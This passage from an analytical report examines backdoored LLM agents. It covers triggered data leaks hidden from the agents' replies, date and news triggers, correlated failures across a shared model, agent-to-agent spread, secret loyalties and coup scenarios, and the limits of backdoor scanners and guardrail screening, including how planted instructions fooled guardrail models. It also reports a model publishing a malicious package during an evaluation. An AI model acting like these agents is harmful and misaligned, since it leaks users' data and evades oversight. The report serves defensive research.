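More steps can also make the harm worse after the backdoor activates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that retrieve stored information about a user and send it out disguised as an ordinary search. The attacker's server replies, and its replies can lead the user to reveal more. The backdoor activated in more than 94% of triggered tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, although the researchers used invented user profiles and sandboxed tools.

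Human review helps if the reviewer sees what the agent did and not just what it reported. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave a command-line agent a date-triggered backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, and also trained it not to mention that it was leaking credentials. Its replies revealed the leak in only 0.16% of triggered tests. A manager who read only the replies would almost never have noticed the leak, but someone who read the commands could have seen the extra one. However, if the retailer's agent made 2,000 tool calls a day and each took 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours a day.

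The harm also depends on whether the retailer can undo the action. It can correct a wrong refund or restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a customer's address once an attacker has it. Restoring files requires backups that the agent couldn't delete, and if the retailer also restores a poisoned model or memory, the agent can be triggered again.

Some actions quickly become hard to undo. In one of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, a model that was supposed to be in a simulation published a malicious software package on a real public site. In the roughly one hour the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had no backdoor, but a triggered agent with permission to publish software could do the same.

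### Harm that leaves the task intact

By 2024, researchers had shown that backdoored agents could take harmful actions. *BadAgent* tested agents that ran operating-system commands, browsed websites and shopped online. Some triggers were in the user's request and others in the environment, such as on a web page. The triggered agents downloaded malware, clicked on malicious page elements or bought a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, but the main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker who controls a small share of the data could do.

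In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, also from 2024, Yang and others distinguished backdoors that change the final result from those that change only an intermediate step. A customer whose agent buys the wrong product has a reason to complain, but she probably won't notice if it buys the right product and sends her details through an untrusted service along the way.

The redirection test by Boisvert and colleagues supports this distinction. A web agent visited the attacker's site in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of tasks. At the same poisoning rate, agents that leaked data instead completed 14% to 16%. All of these agents completed few tasks, but redirection kept the agent from finishing about two thirds of those it might otherwise have completed.

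Harm that fits the task is therefore harder to notice, at least in this one comparison. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that a backdoored agent could also, for example, change permissions, delete data or email sensitive information through an approved service. The email would fit into ordinary office work, while deleting files the agent needs would probably stop the task.

An attacker who wants to steal data for months needs the agent to look normal after each theft. If the goal is one large disruption, the agent only has to look normal until the backdoor fires, and the attacker would gain most by firing it in many agents at once.

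### One model in many agents

If many companies build agents on the same backdoored upstream model, the agents share a hidden fault even if the companies have nothing else in common. Their failures are then correlated, meaning they tend to happen together because they share a cause. Boisvert and colleagues say that one compromised model could affect thousands of deployments. They infer this from how concentrated the AI supply chain is, and they didn't measure how many agents share a model or how many copies would keep the backdoor.

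A single compromised release of popular software can spread a harmful instruction to many users in the same way. In July 2025, an attacker inserted an instruction for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for a widely used code editor. A syntax error stopped the instruction from running. This attack didn't involve a learned backdoor.

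An attacker who uses a trigger phrase has to get it in front of each agent. If the trigger is a date, it reaches every agent whose instructions include the date, with no further work by the attacker. In Pallakonda and colleagues' *Sleeper Cell* experiment, which used a date trigger, the triggered agent leaked credentials in 99.6% of tests, averaged across a range of settings for output randomness. It also leaked them in 0.7% of tests with dates before the trigger date.

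That is strong evidence that a date can work as a trigger in one agent, but the researchers tested only a model with 4 billion parameters, one tool and synthetic requests, and they didn't test many agents at once. In practice, some deployers would leave the date out of the instructions or block the tool, and further training might have weakened the backdoor in some copies. The trigger doesn't have to be an explicit date, however. MATS, a research training programme, describes experiments with backdoors that activate when a model reads news headlines from after its training data ends. Such a backdoor would probably activate in different agents over days or weeks, as they came across recent news.

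The 0.7% rate of accidental leaks could also reveal a large attack. If 1,000 agents each handled 100 tasks a day, they would leak credentials about 700 times a day before the date arrived. Users wouldn't see the leaks in the agents' replies, but any company that monitored outgoing traffic would have many chances to notice them.

To see why correlation matters, suppose 1,000 companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of failing seriously on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent will fail per day, and ten or more will fail on the same day about once in 9 million days.

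Now suppose all the agents share a backdoored model and have no other faults. The backdoor has a 0.1% chance of firing on any given day, and it fires in every agent at once. The average is still one failure a day, but nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 agents fail. The formula for the variance shows the difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

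Here $X$ is the number of failures in a day, $n$ is the number of agents, $p$ is each agent's chance of failing on a given day, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. The standard deviation of $X$, the square root of its variance, is about 1 when $\rho=0$ and about 32 when $\rho=1$.

A less extreme case would still be serious. If 300 of the companies used the model and the backdoor fired in 90% of their agents, 270 companies would need help on the same day. Specialists who could help 20 companies a day would easily keep up with the independent failures, but would need two weeks to reach all 270. The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real chance that a widely used model contains a backdoor.

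Sharing a model has one advantage for defenders. If one company finds the backdoor before the date, it can warn all the others, whereas fixing an independent fault in one agent does nothing for the rest. But a warning wouldn't reach everyone, because compressed, merged and offline copies can stay in use after the maker withdraws the original.

### Spread from one agent to another

Agents could also activate each other's backdoors. A triggered agent could include the trigger in emails or shared notes it writes, and another agent built on the same model might read it.

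*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models a related problem, in which compromised agents compromise others. It divides agents into a connected group, which can send messages and write to shared memory, and a more isolated group, which reads some of that material. Before someone removes it, each compromised connected agent compromises on average $a$ more connected agents and $b$ isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises $c$ connected agents and $d$ isolated ones. If $a$ and $d$ are both below 1, an outbreak would die out within either group alone. Together, the two groups can still keep it growing if:

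$$bc>(1-a)(1-d)$$

With the paper's illustrative values of $a=0.75$, $b=0.40$, $c=0.55$ and $d=0.45$, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the outbreak grows. A company that assessed each group separately would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The AgentWorm study provides some experimental evidence for this kind of spread. A single message made an OpenClaw agent save the attacker's instructions in its startup file and pass them to other agents. This sequence worked in 63% of trials, and running the agents in a temporary sandbox reduced that to zero. The study used planted instructions rather than a learned backdoor, so it shows that agents can pass on harmful text but doesn't show that a backdoor has spread this way.

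### From a large incident to a catastrophe

A mass leak from customer-service agents would do a lot of damage, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe. People who argue that backdoors could cause one usually assume that agents will gain control over more important systems.

**Critical infrastructure.** States have already attacked industrial equipment with ordinary malware. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Stuxnet, which sabotaged part of a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. It also points to rapid government adoption of AI. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

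However, a contract doesn't show that an agent can shut down a power station. The backdoored agents in published experiments mostly worked in simulated shops, browsers and command lines, so the threat to infrastructure is an inference. The main reason for doubt is that an operator can give an agent read-only access, or require its actions to be approved by a separate system that it can't change. The danger depends largely on whether operators keep these limits as agents become more useful.

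**Code.** A coding agent can do harm long after it finishes a task, because companies keep running the code it wrote. *Sleeper Agents* found up to five times as many vulnerabilities in code written when the trigger was present. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a much larger attack in late 2028. In their scenario, agents write about 95% of new code at leading US technology companies, and Chinese intelligence officers poison the public code used to train a popular agent, which then adds subtle flaws only to American software. The agent's maker discovers this nine months later, by which time nobody can tell which code is safe.

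The assumption that agents will write most code is reasonable. Large technology companies had already reported that AI generated 25% to 30% of their new code, and the creator of one coding agent said that AI wrote all of his own contributions in December 2025. It is less clear that the attack would work. Even if an agent could learn to add a different flaw to each program, the attacker would have to keep the flaws rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes and still find and exploit them.

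Banerjee and Aarne give a real example of the first step. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. If the report is right, a stranger's text influenced a leading model. But helping users bypass safety rules is a much simpler effect than adding hidden flaws to other people's software.

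A backdoor might pass from one model to the next if a backdoored agent recorded the traces used to train another. Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated part of this process in their environment-poisoning experiment, where a student model learned to leak data by training on a teacher's bad traces. However, the teacher had no backdoor. A backdoored teacher would produce normal traces unless it encountered its trigger while recording them.

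A backdoor may also spread through training data that looks harmless. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite research in which traits passed between models this way. It is still speculative whether a backdoor that misuses tools could pass through several generations of models. If each new model had an independent 80% chance of inheriting the backdoor, it would have about a 33% chance of surviving five generations. A model that deliberately tried to preserve the backdoor might improve those odds, but that would require much more than a fixed response to a trigger.

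**Secret loyalties.** A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats this as one of the main ways AI could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Secretly loyal AI systems could weaken that protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

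Lamerton and Roger built a limited version of such a model. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, if these would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations in which the user already held suitable extreme views, but at most 1% of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician. Reaching 70% took about 60,000 training conversations, while an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase and response worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

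These models had no tools and only talked to users. The experiment didn't test whether they would make plans on the politician's behalf. They were less reliable in conversations that differed more from their training. Banerjee and Aarne, who take the threat seriously, say current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker.

The part of that judgement that concerns agency now looks less secure. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days without a person directing the individual steps. They were pursuing the goal of their evaluation, though, and had no hidden loyalty to anyone. The incident is evidence that agents can carry out long operations, but not that an attacker could give them a lasting secret aim.

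*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a good argument against simply joining such results together. Evidence for every link in a chain doesn't show that the whole chain would work, because a result from one experiment may not hold under different conditions. In public sources up to 5 August 2026, its author found no case of a hidden backdoor reaching many agents and then causing large-scale destruction. A coup would require a single model with a loyalty that survived retraining, stayed hidden from its operators and worked through tools in situations its attacker hadn't foreseen. Researchers have so far tested only simplified pieces of this, mostly in separate models.

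## How well can a model be checked before it is deployed?

The retailer could avoid most of this harm by finding the backdoor before it connects the model to any tools, when it can still discard a bad model with little loss. But the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and the retailer has to find that trigger without knowing anything about it.

### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

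Suppose the trigger appears in a share $q$ of the requests that the retailer might use as tests. If it runs $n$ random tests, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one request in a million, the probability that 10,000 tests all miss it is $0.999999^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. The retailer would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and would still have to notice the leak when it happened.

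The chance that an ordinary input contains the trigger is probably lower than one in a million. An attacker who picks five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $3\times10^{22}$ possible sequences, and ordinary customers will practically never type the chosen one.

Testers can do better than random requests by guessing what might trigger a backdoor. If the retailer tried several future years as the date in the agent's instructions and read the resulting tool calls, it would probably catch a date-triggered backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*. It could also vary the customer's language or location. These tests are easy enough to be worth running, but they cover only the triggers testers think of.

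### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

A scanner can't try every possible trigger either. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce text from its own training data, which may include the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison. It runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed.

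The scanner first gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model continues the text and often produces something close to a message it memorised in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token, to vary the outputs. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

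That still leaves hundreds of passages to search. The scanner groups similar outputs, looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and joins the ones that overlap. It then keeps the fragments from the largest group. These usually include many harmless phrases as well as the trigger.

It then cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and treats each one as a candidate trigger. It puts the candidate in front of an ordinary prompt and measures how the model reacts:

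- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, and the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A request for a poem has many possible openings, so entropy is high. If the trigger forces one fixed reply, entropy falls almost to zero.
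- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner combines these into one loss for each candidate $x$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The loss is a weighted sum of the three scores for each prompt $p$, averaged over the set of prompts $P$. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each score counts. A low loss is suspicious. The entropy score also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both behaviours lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

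The divergence score is the least obvious of the three:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\ldots,b_S$ are the tokens the model generates from the prompt alone, and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one when the candidate is placed before the prompt. Dividing by $\log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, makes scores comparable across models with different vocabularies. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, if the candidate lowers the probability of each of these tokens from 0.5 to 0.001, the score falls from about −0.07 to −0.67.

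The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it has the model write programs with and without the candidate and checks them with a code-analysis tool. It flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

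### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two kinds of backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed hostile reply (88%) and 5 of the 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, its search ranked pieces of the hostile reply above the trigger, because the model had memorised those too. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring fragments. One of the insecure-code detections was partly luck, because the string the scanner found looks nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That is still useful to a defender, because it shows that something is wrong with the model.

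The 88% figure is harder to apply to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile reply. The researchers trained 39 of them, from five base models, on data that was half poisoned. The result shows that the scanner works across several models and training methods, but it is little evidence that the scanner would find other triggers. The heavy poisoning may also have helped, since the scanner depends on memorised examples. A backdoor that the retailer picked up from a hundred bad traces among thousands of good ones might leave far fewer memorised examples to recover.

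The false positive result is also weaker than it looks. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of 13 clean models all passing is $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^{13}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 0.21$$

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags about a fifth of all clean models could still have produced this result. To lower the upper limit on the false positive rate to 1%, the researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

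They say that their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is mostly true of the search, but the final test needs a score that detects the bad behaviour, and they used a different score for each kind of backdoor. They also changed the weights in the loss, setting attention to 0.6 and entropy to 0.2 for the insecure-code search and swapping the two for the fixed-output search.

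Neither score would suit the retailer's agent. If the agent makes one extra tool call and then completes the refund, it still gives different customers different answers and writes no insecure code. The retailer would need a score that counts messages to unfamiliar addresses, and a simulated shop where the agent has tools to misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could design new scores, but they didn't test agents. They also put every candidate trigger before the user's prompt, whereas an agent might encounter its trigger deep inside a customer record.

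Microsoft lists other limits in its announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss some backdoors, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images, so it is unproven for agents that browse by looking at screenshots. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

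Even so, scanning is the most useful check for a retailer that has downloaded a model and doesn't know what to look for. It would make sense to scan once before fine-tuning, which may weaken the model's memory of any poisoned examples from the publisher, and again afterwards in case the fine-tuning traces contained poison.

### What other checks need to know

Other checks need different kinds of access to the model, and several need the tester to know something about the backdoor already.

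Scanners for older classifiers usually assume a target output and search for a trigger that causes it. They can try every output because a classifier has few. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, notes that a language model has up to $32{,}000^7$ possible outputs of only seven tokens. It therefore searches for the attacker's output and ignores the trigger.

This works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence also learns that each token follows from the ones before it, and this link partly remains when the trigger is absent. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts, starts the model's answer to each with the same token, and follows the most probable continuation. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. The continuation depends on the prompt in a clean model, but in a backdoored model one sequence can remain highly probable whatever the prompt is. BAIT flags the model if the average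 probability of that sequence's tokens exceeds 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the search can choose the wrong word. One backdoored model was supposed to say that it had kidnapped the user. After "We", the next word of the attacker's sentence had an estimated probability of 0.17, and a harmless word had 0.26. BAIT handles such cases by looking one word further ahead. The word after the harmless one had a probability of 0.17, while the word after the attacker's had 0.99, so BAIT chose the attacker's word.

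On 122 open-weight models, the BAIT scanner had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Older search methods, adapted to language models, averaged about 0.61. BAIT also correctly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones among the 20 larger models, some of which had 70 billion parameters. Scans took from about five minutes to an hour and a half, and models with large vocabularies took the longest.

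Shen and colleagues tested one poisoned agent, with a backdoor from *BadAgent*. It scored 0.92, and a clean version scored 0.48. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single poisoned agent that scored just above the threshold. BAIT also relies mainly on the attacker's output being the same each time. A backdoor that leaks a different customer's details each time might be harder to detect, although the attacker's address would stay the same. When the researchers acted as an attacker who knew how BAIT works, they produced a model that scored just below the threshold, but it lost a third of its performance on ordinary tasks and misbehaved on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

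BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on fixed-output models they had trained. It found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and for one family it did not finish within 24 hours. Their result needs some caution too, because they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner. But it suggests that a scanner's detection rate can fall considerably when its developers don't choose the test models, and the 88% for Microsoft's scanner also comes from its own developers.

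ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) tests a model using only text. The tester writes a prompt containing several worked examples, a few of which demonstrate a new dummy backdoor. A model that already has a backdoor tends to copy the dummy one, while a clean model follows the majority of the examples. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that ICLScan needed only 10 to 20 queries and was almost perfect in its developers' tests, but that the tester has to know what type of bad output to demonstrate. Even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact hostile reply, it found at most two thirds of the backdoors in any model family, and none in one family.

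Hasan and Hossain propose an even simpler check. They send the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then use each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. Starting from 20 prompts for each of six backdoored models, they found the backdoor in five of the models. Sending the same prompt ten times revealed the backdoor in only one of the 120 prompt-model combinations, and that prompt mentioned lost credentials, which was close to a trigger.

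The check worked from only 19.2% of the starting prompts overall, and the rate varied widely between models. It worked from ten of the 20 prompts for one model, one prompt for each of two others, and none for the model it missed. At the overall rate, 20 independent prompts would almost always find the backdoor, but if each prompt has a 5% chance, they would find it only about 64% of the time. The method also raised two false alarms on one of the six clean models, both because the model happened to mention surveillance.

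This was an easy test. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were ordinary requests on topics such as stealing data. A conversation can drift into those topics, but it is much less likely to include an arbitrary string that serves as a trigger. The tester also has to recognise a malicious answer, which was simple here because the models printed the name of the attack. The loops are therefore a reasonable first check for someone who can only send a model text, but passing them is weak evidence that the model is safe.

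Someone with the weights can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of models from the *Sleeper Agents* work. The probes could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour, but Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor. The retailer has no such prompts before deployment. A probe might be more useful on a running agent, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

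The retailer may find it easier to guess what bad action an attacker wants, such as sending customer data to a stranger, than to guess the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested in 2025 whether knowing the bad action is enough to work back to the trigger. They studied semantic triggers, which are topics or situations instead of exact strings. They searched for a change in the model's activations that would produce the bad action on ordinary prompts, then compared that change with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that people can roughly label.

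The method worked on simple backdoors. For a model that refused any request about fruit, it found features about fruit. In a blind test, one researcher built a model that gave a fixed response to astrology combined with prophetic language, and another identified the trigger knowing only that response. The responses of these toy models often hinted at the trigger, although the fruit result also held when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer".

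The methods then failed in more realistic settings. The researchers taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning but had no recognisable link to peanuts. Qin and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and have stopped pursuing it.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes another way to find the trigger from the bad action, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The tester doesn't have to rely on the model's answer, because anyone can put the stated trigger in a prompt and see what happens. The paper reports better results than six existing defences in tests on five attacks. However, the method assumes that the tester knows the target behaviour, and it requires far more resources than traditional defences.

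| Check | Access needed | What the tester must already know or have |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A score that registers the bad behaviour |
| BAIT | Probabilities of the next token | Some ordinary prompts, and a backdoor with a fixed output |
| ICLScan | Text only | The type of bad output |
| Output-to-input loops | Text only | A way to recognise a malicious answer |
| Activation probes | Weights | Prompts that set off the backdoor |
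| Recovery of semantic triggers | Weights | The bad action |
| Training a model to state its trigger | Permission to train the model | The bad action |

A retailer that downloads an open-weight model can try all of these. If it rents a model through an interface, it can use the two text-only checks, and BAIT if the interface returns probabilities. Shen and colleagues identified the backdoors they had planted in three OpenAI models, even though the interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. A retailer that rents a model has to rely on the provider to run the checks that need weights.

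### How many alarms would be real?

A model hub has a harder job than the retailer because it has to scan everything. Suppose that it hosts a million models and 100 of them are poisoned. Give its scanner the 88% detection rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, and assume a false positive rate of 1%, which is far better than their 13 clean models can establish:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
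|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean models | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

This example uses an invented number of poisoned models. In a hub of about one million models, a detector with a false positive rate of about 1% would raise 10,087 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. At a false positive rate of 21%, it would raise about 210,000 alarms. The rate would need to be near 0.01% for there to be roughly as many real alarms as false ones.

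False alarms are easier to handle when the scanner reports something a person can test. A scanner that returns only a score leaves the hub with thousands of suspicious models and no way to tell which ones have backdoors. Microsoft's scanner returns a candidate trigger, which a person can try. With the clean model that nearly raised an alarm, a person would have seen that the phrase made the answers similar but not harmful. If each check took ten minutes, 10,087 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, which a large hub could manage. The hub could also run a second scanner on the flagged models first, although two scanners that both look for fixed outputs would probably make some of the same mistakes.

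False alarms cost the retailer much less. It is checking one model, and if the scanner flags it, the retailer can often pick another. Its greater worry is the poisoned model that passes. With the same figures, a downloaded model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being poisoned before the scan. If it passes, the chance is:

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{12}{12+989{,}901}\approx\frac{1}{82{,}000}$$

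Passing the scan therefore cuts the risk about eightfold, but only for the kind of backdoor on which the researchers measured the 88%. If the scanner can't detect extra tool calls at all, passing it doesn't change the risk of a leaking agent.

### Could an attacker make a backdoor undetectable?

Better scanners might fix many of these problems, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no practical scanner can exist. They wanted to replace the informal claim that a backdoor is hard to find with a mathematical definition. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $D$ any test that runs in a reasonable amount of time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

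$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=\text{flag}]-\Pr[D(h)=\text{flag}]\big|\approx 0$$

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate. A scanner that flagged 88% of these backdoored models would have to flag about 88% of clean ones too, so it would be no better than flagging models at random.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two versions of its result, which depend on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send inputs and observe outputs, an attacker can use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to hide a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. This version gives no guarantee against someone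 who can read the weights.

In the stronger version, the tester has the weights and the training data but still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and changes only the random numbers used to start it. A tester could distinguish those numbers from properly generated ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

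The theorem applies only if the attacker controls the training process and the cryptographic problems are as hard as experts think. The stronger version covers only particular kinds of classifier, such as a network with a single hidden layer, and not the large language models that people use as agents. The paper leaves open whether the same technique works for other popular training methods. The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every model, but it doesn't show that scanners must fail on the models the retailer is likely to download.

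Attackers who plant backdoors through poisoned data probably can't reach this standard. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect such backdoors to be detectable, because existing methods can pick up statistical traces of poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result, that poisoned labels can't install a rule for recognising triggers that is easy for the attacker to use but computationally infeasible for anyone else to work out.

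If training on poisoned examples teaches a model a backdoor's secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

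This proof doesn't give the retailer a tool for checking models for backdoors. It assumes that the defender has the weights and a set of inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, and Kaneko says that an attacker can make such examples hard to get. It also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in 2024 work by Draguns and others that Kaneko cites.

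For now, the practical limit on detection matters more than the theoretical one. An attacker only needs a backdoor that gets past the scanners people actually run, not every possible test, and an extra tool call may already do that. Kaneko's result would help the retailer more after an attack than before one. If the retailer's logs held enough requests that had set off a leak, along with ordinary ones that hadn't, it could train a model to recognise the trigger and block new versions of it.

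## Can a backdoor be caught in the training data or while the agent runs?

A scanner that examines a finished model has to work without the trigger. But if a vendor poisoned the retailer's traces, those traces contain both the trigger and the leak before fine-tuning starts. The trigger also appears in the running agent's input when an attacker uses the backdoor.

### Screening traces with guardrail models

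Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over their poisoned training sets to see whether a careful developer could have removed the bad samples first. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent:

| Guardrail model | Shop, direct poisoning | Web, direct poisoning | Shop, environment poisoning | Web, environment poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
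| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AprielGuard | 4.3 / 6.3 | 3.19 / 0.62 | 9.7 / 6.5 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8 / 51.8 | 7.46 / 9.32 | 20.8 / 50.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 |

In direct poisoning, a harmless-looking trigger comes just before the leak, and each guardrail model caught less than 8% of the poisoned samples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rates, but it flagged clean web samples more often than poisoned ones, so discarding the same share of samples at random would have removed more of the poisoned ones.

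GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged about half of the clean shop data. Customer-service traces are full of addresses and card details, and the model flagged these whether or not the agent leaked them. The model's detection rate on shop data was much lower than its false positive rate, probably because Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the model flagged the part of the trace that contained the attack.

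Guardrail models mostly missed environment poisoning, even though it should be easier to spot because the planted instructions are in the traces. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any clean ones, but only 9.7% of the poisoned samples in the shop data. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none in either set. According to the researchers, the planted instructions effectively jailbroke the guardrail models. This is plausible, since a guardrail model is itself a language model and has to read the same text that fooled the teacher.

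The researchers used all four general guardrail models off the shelf, and the results were poor. A filter built for one company's traces might still work, and it could include a list of the servers that the company's agent is supposed to contact.

### What screening leaves behind

If a dataset contains $N$ poisoned samples and a filter removes a share $d$ of them, $N(1-d)$ remain. For the 200 environment-poisoned shop traces and the best detection rate, 20.8%, that is:

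$$200\times(1-0.208)\approx 158$$

Since 100 directly poisoned samples were enough to plant the backdoor, Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive screening.

That may be slightly too pessimistic for a retailer that discards every flagged trace. GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged the wrong part of a poisoned trace. This didn't count as a detection, but the retailer would still discard the trace. If it flagged poisoned traces for containing customer details about as often as clean ones, only about 100 poisoned traces would remain. That is right at the threshold, since 80 samples had almost no effect. But the retailer would also discard half of its clean traces.

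For the web data, AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate would leave about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned samples undetected. Boisvert and colleagues report 372, which fits a rate rounded to 70%. Both figures fall between 225, the smallest number of samples that had any effect in the direct-poisoning experiment, and 454, which produced a 99.1% attack success rate. The backdoor might therefore work only occasionally after screening, or nearly every time. A detection rate of about 82% would have left fewer than 225 poisoned samples.

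These comparisons also assume that both kinds of poisoning have the same threshold, although their triggers differed. The researchers only calculated what would remain after screening. They did not fine-tune a student on the screened data, which would have tested this directly.

### When no single sample looks harmful

Boisvert and colleagues blame the failures on guardrail models checking inputs and outputs in isolation. Whether an action is malicious usually depends on what the user wanted and what happened earlier. A tool call that sends a customer's address to an outside server is normal if the server belongs to the courier, but a guardrail model given only the call can't determine whether it does.

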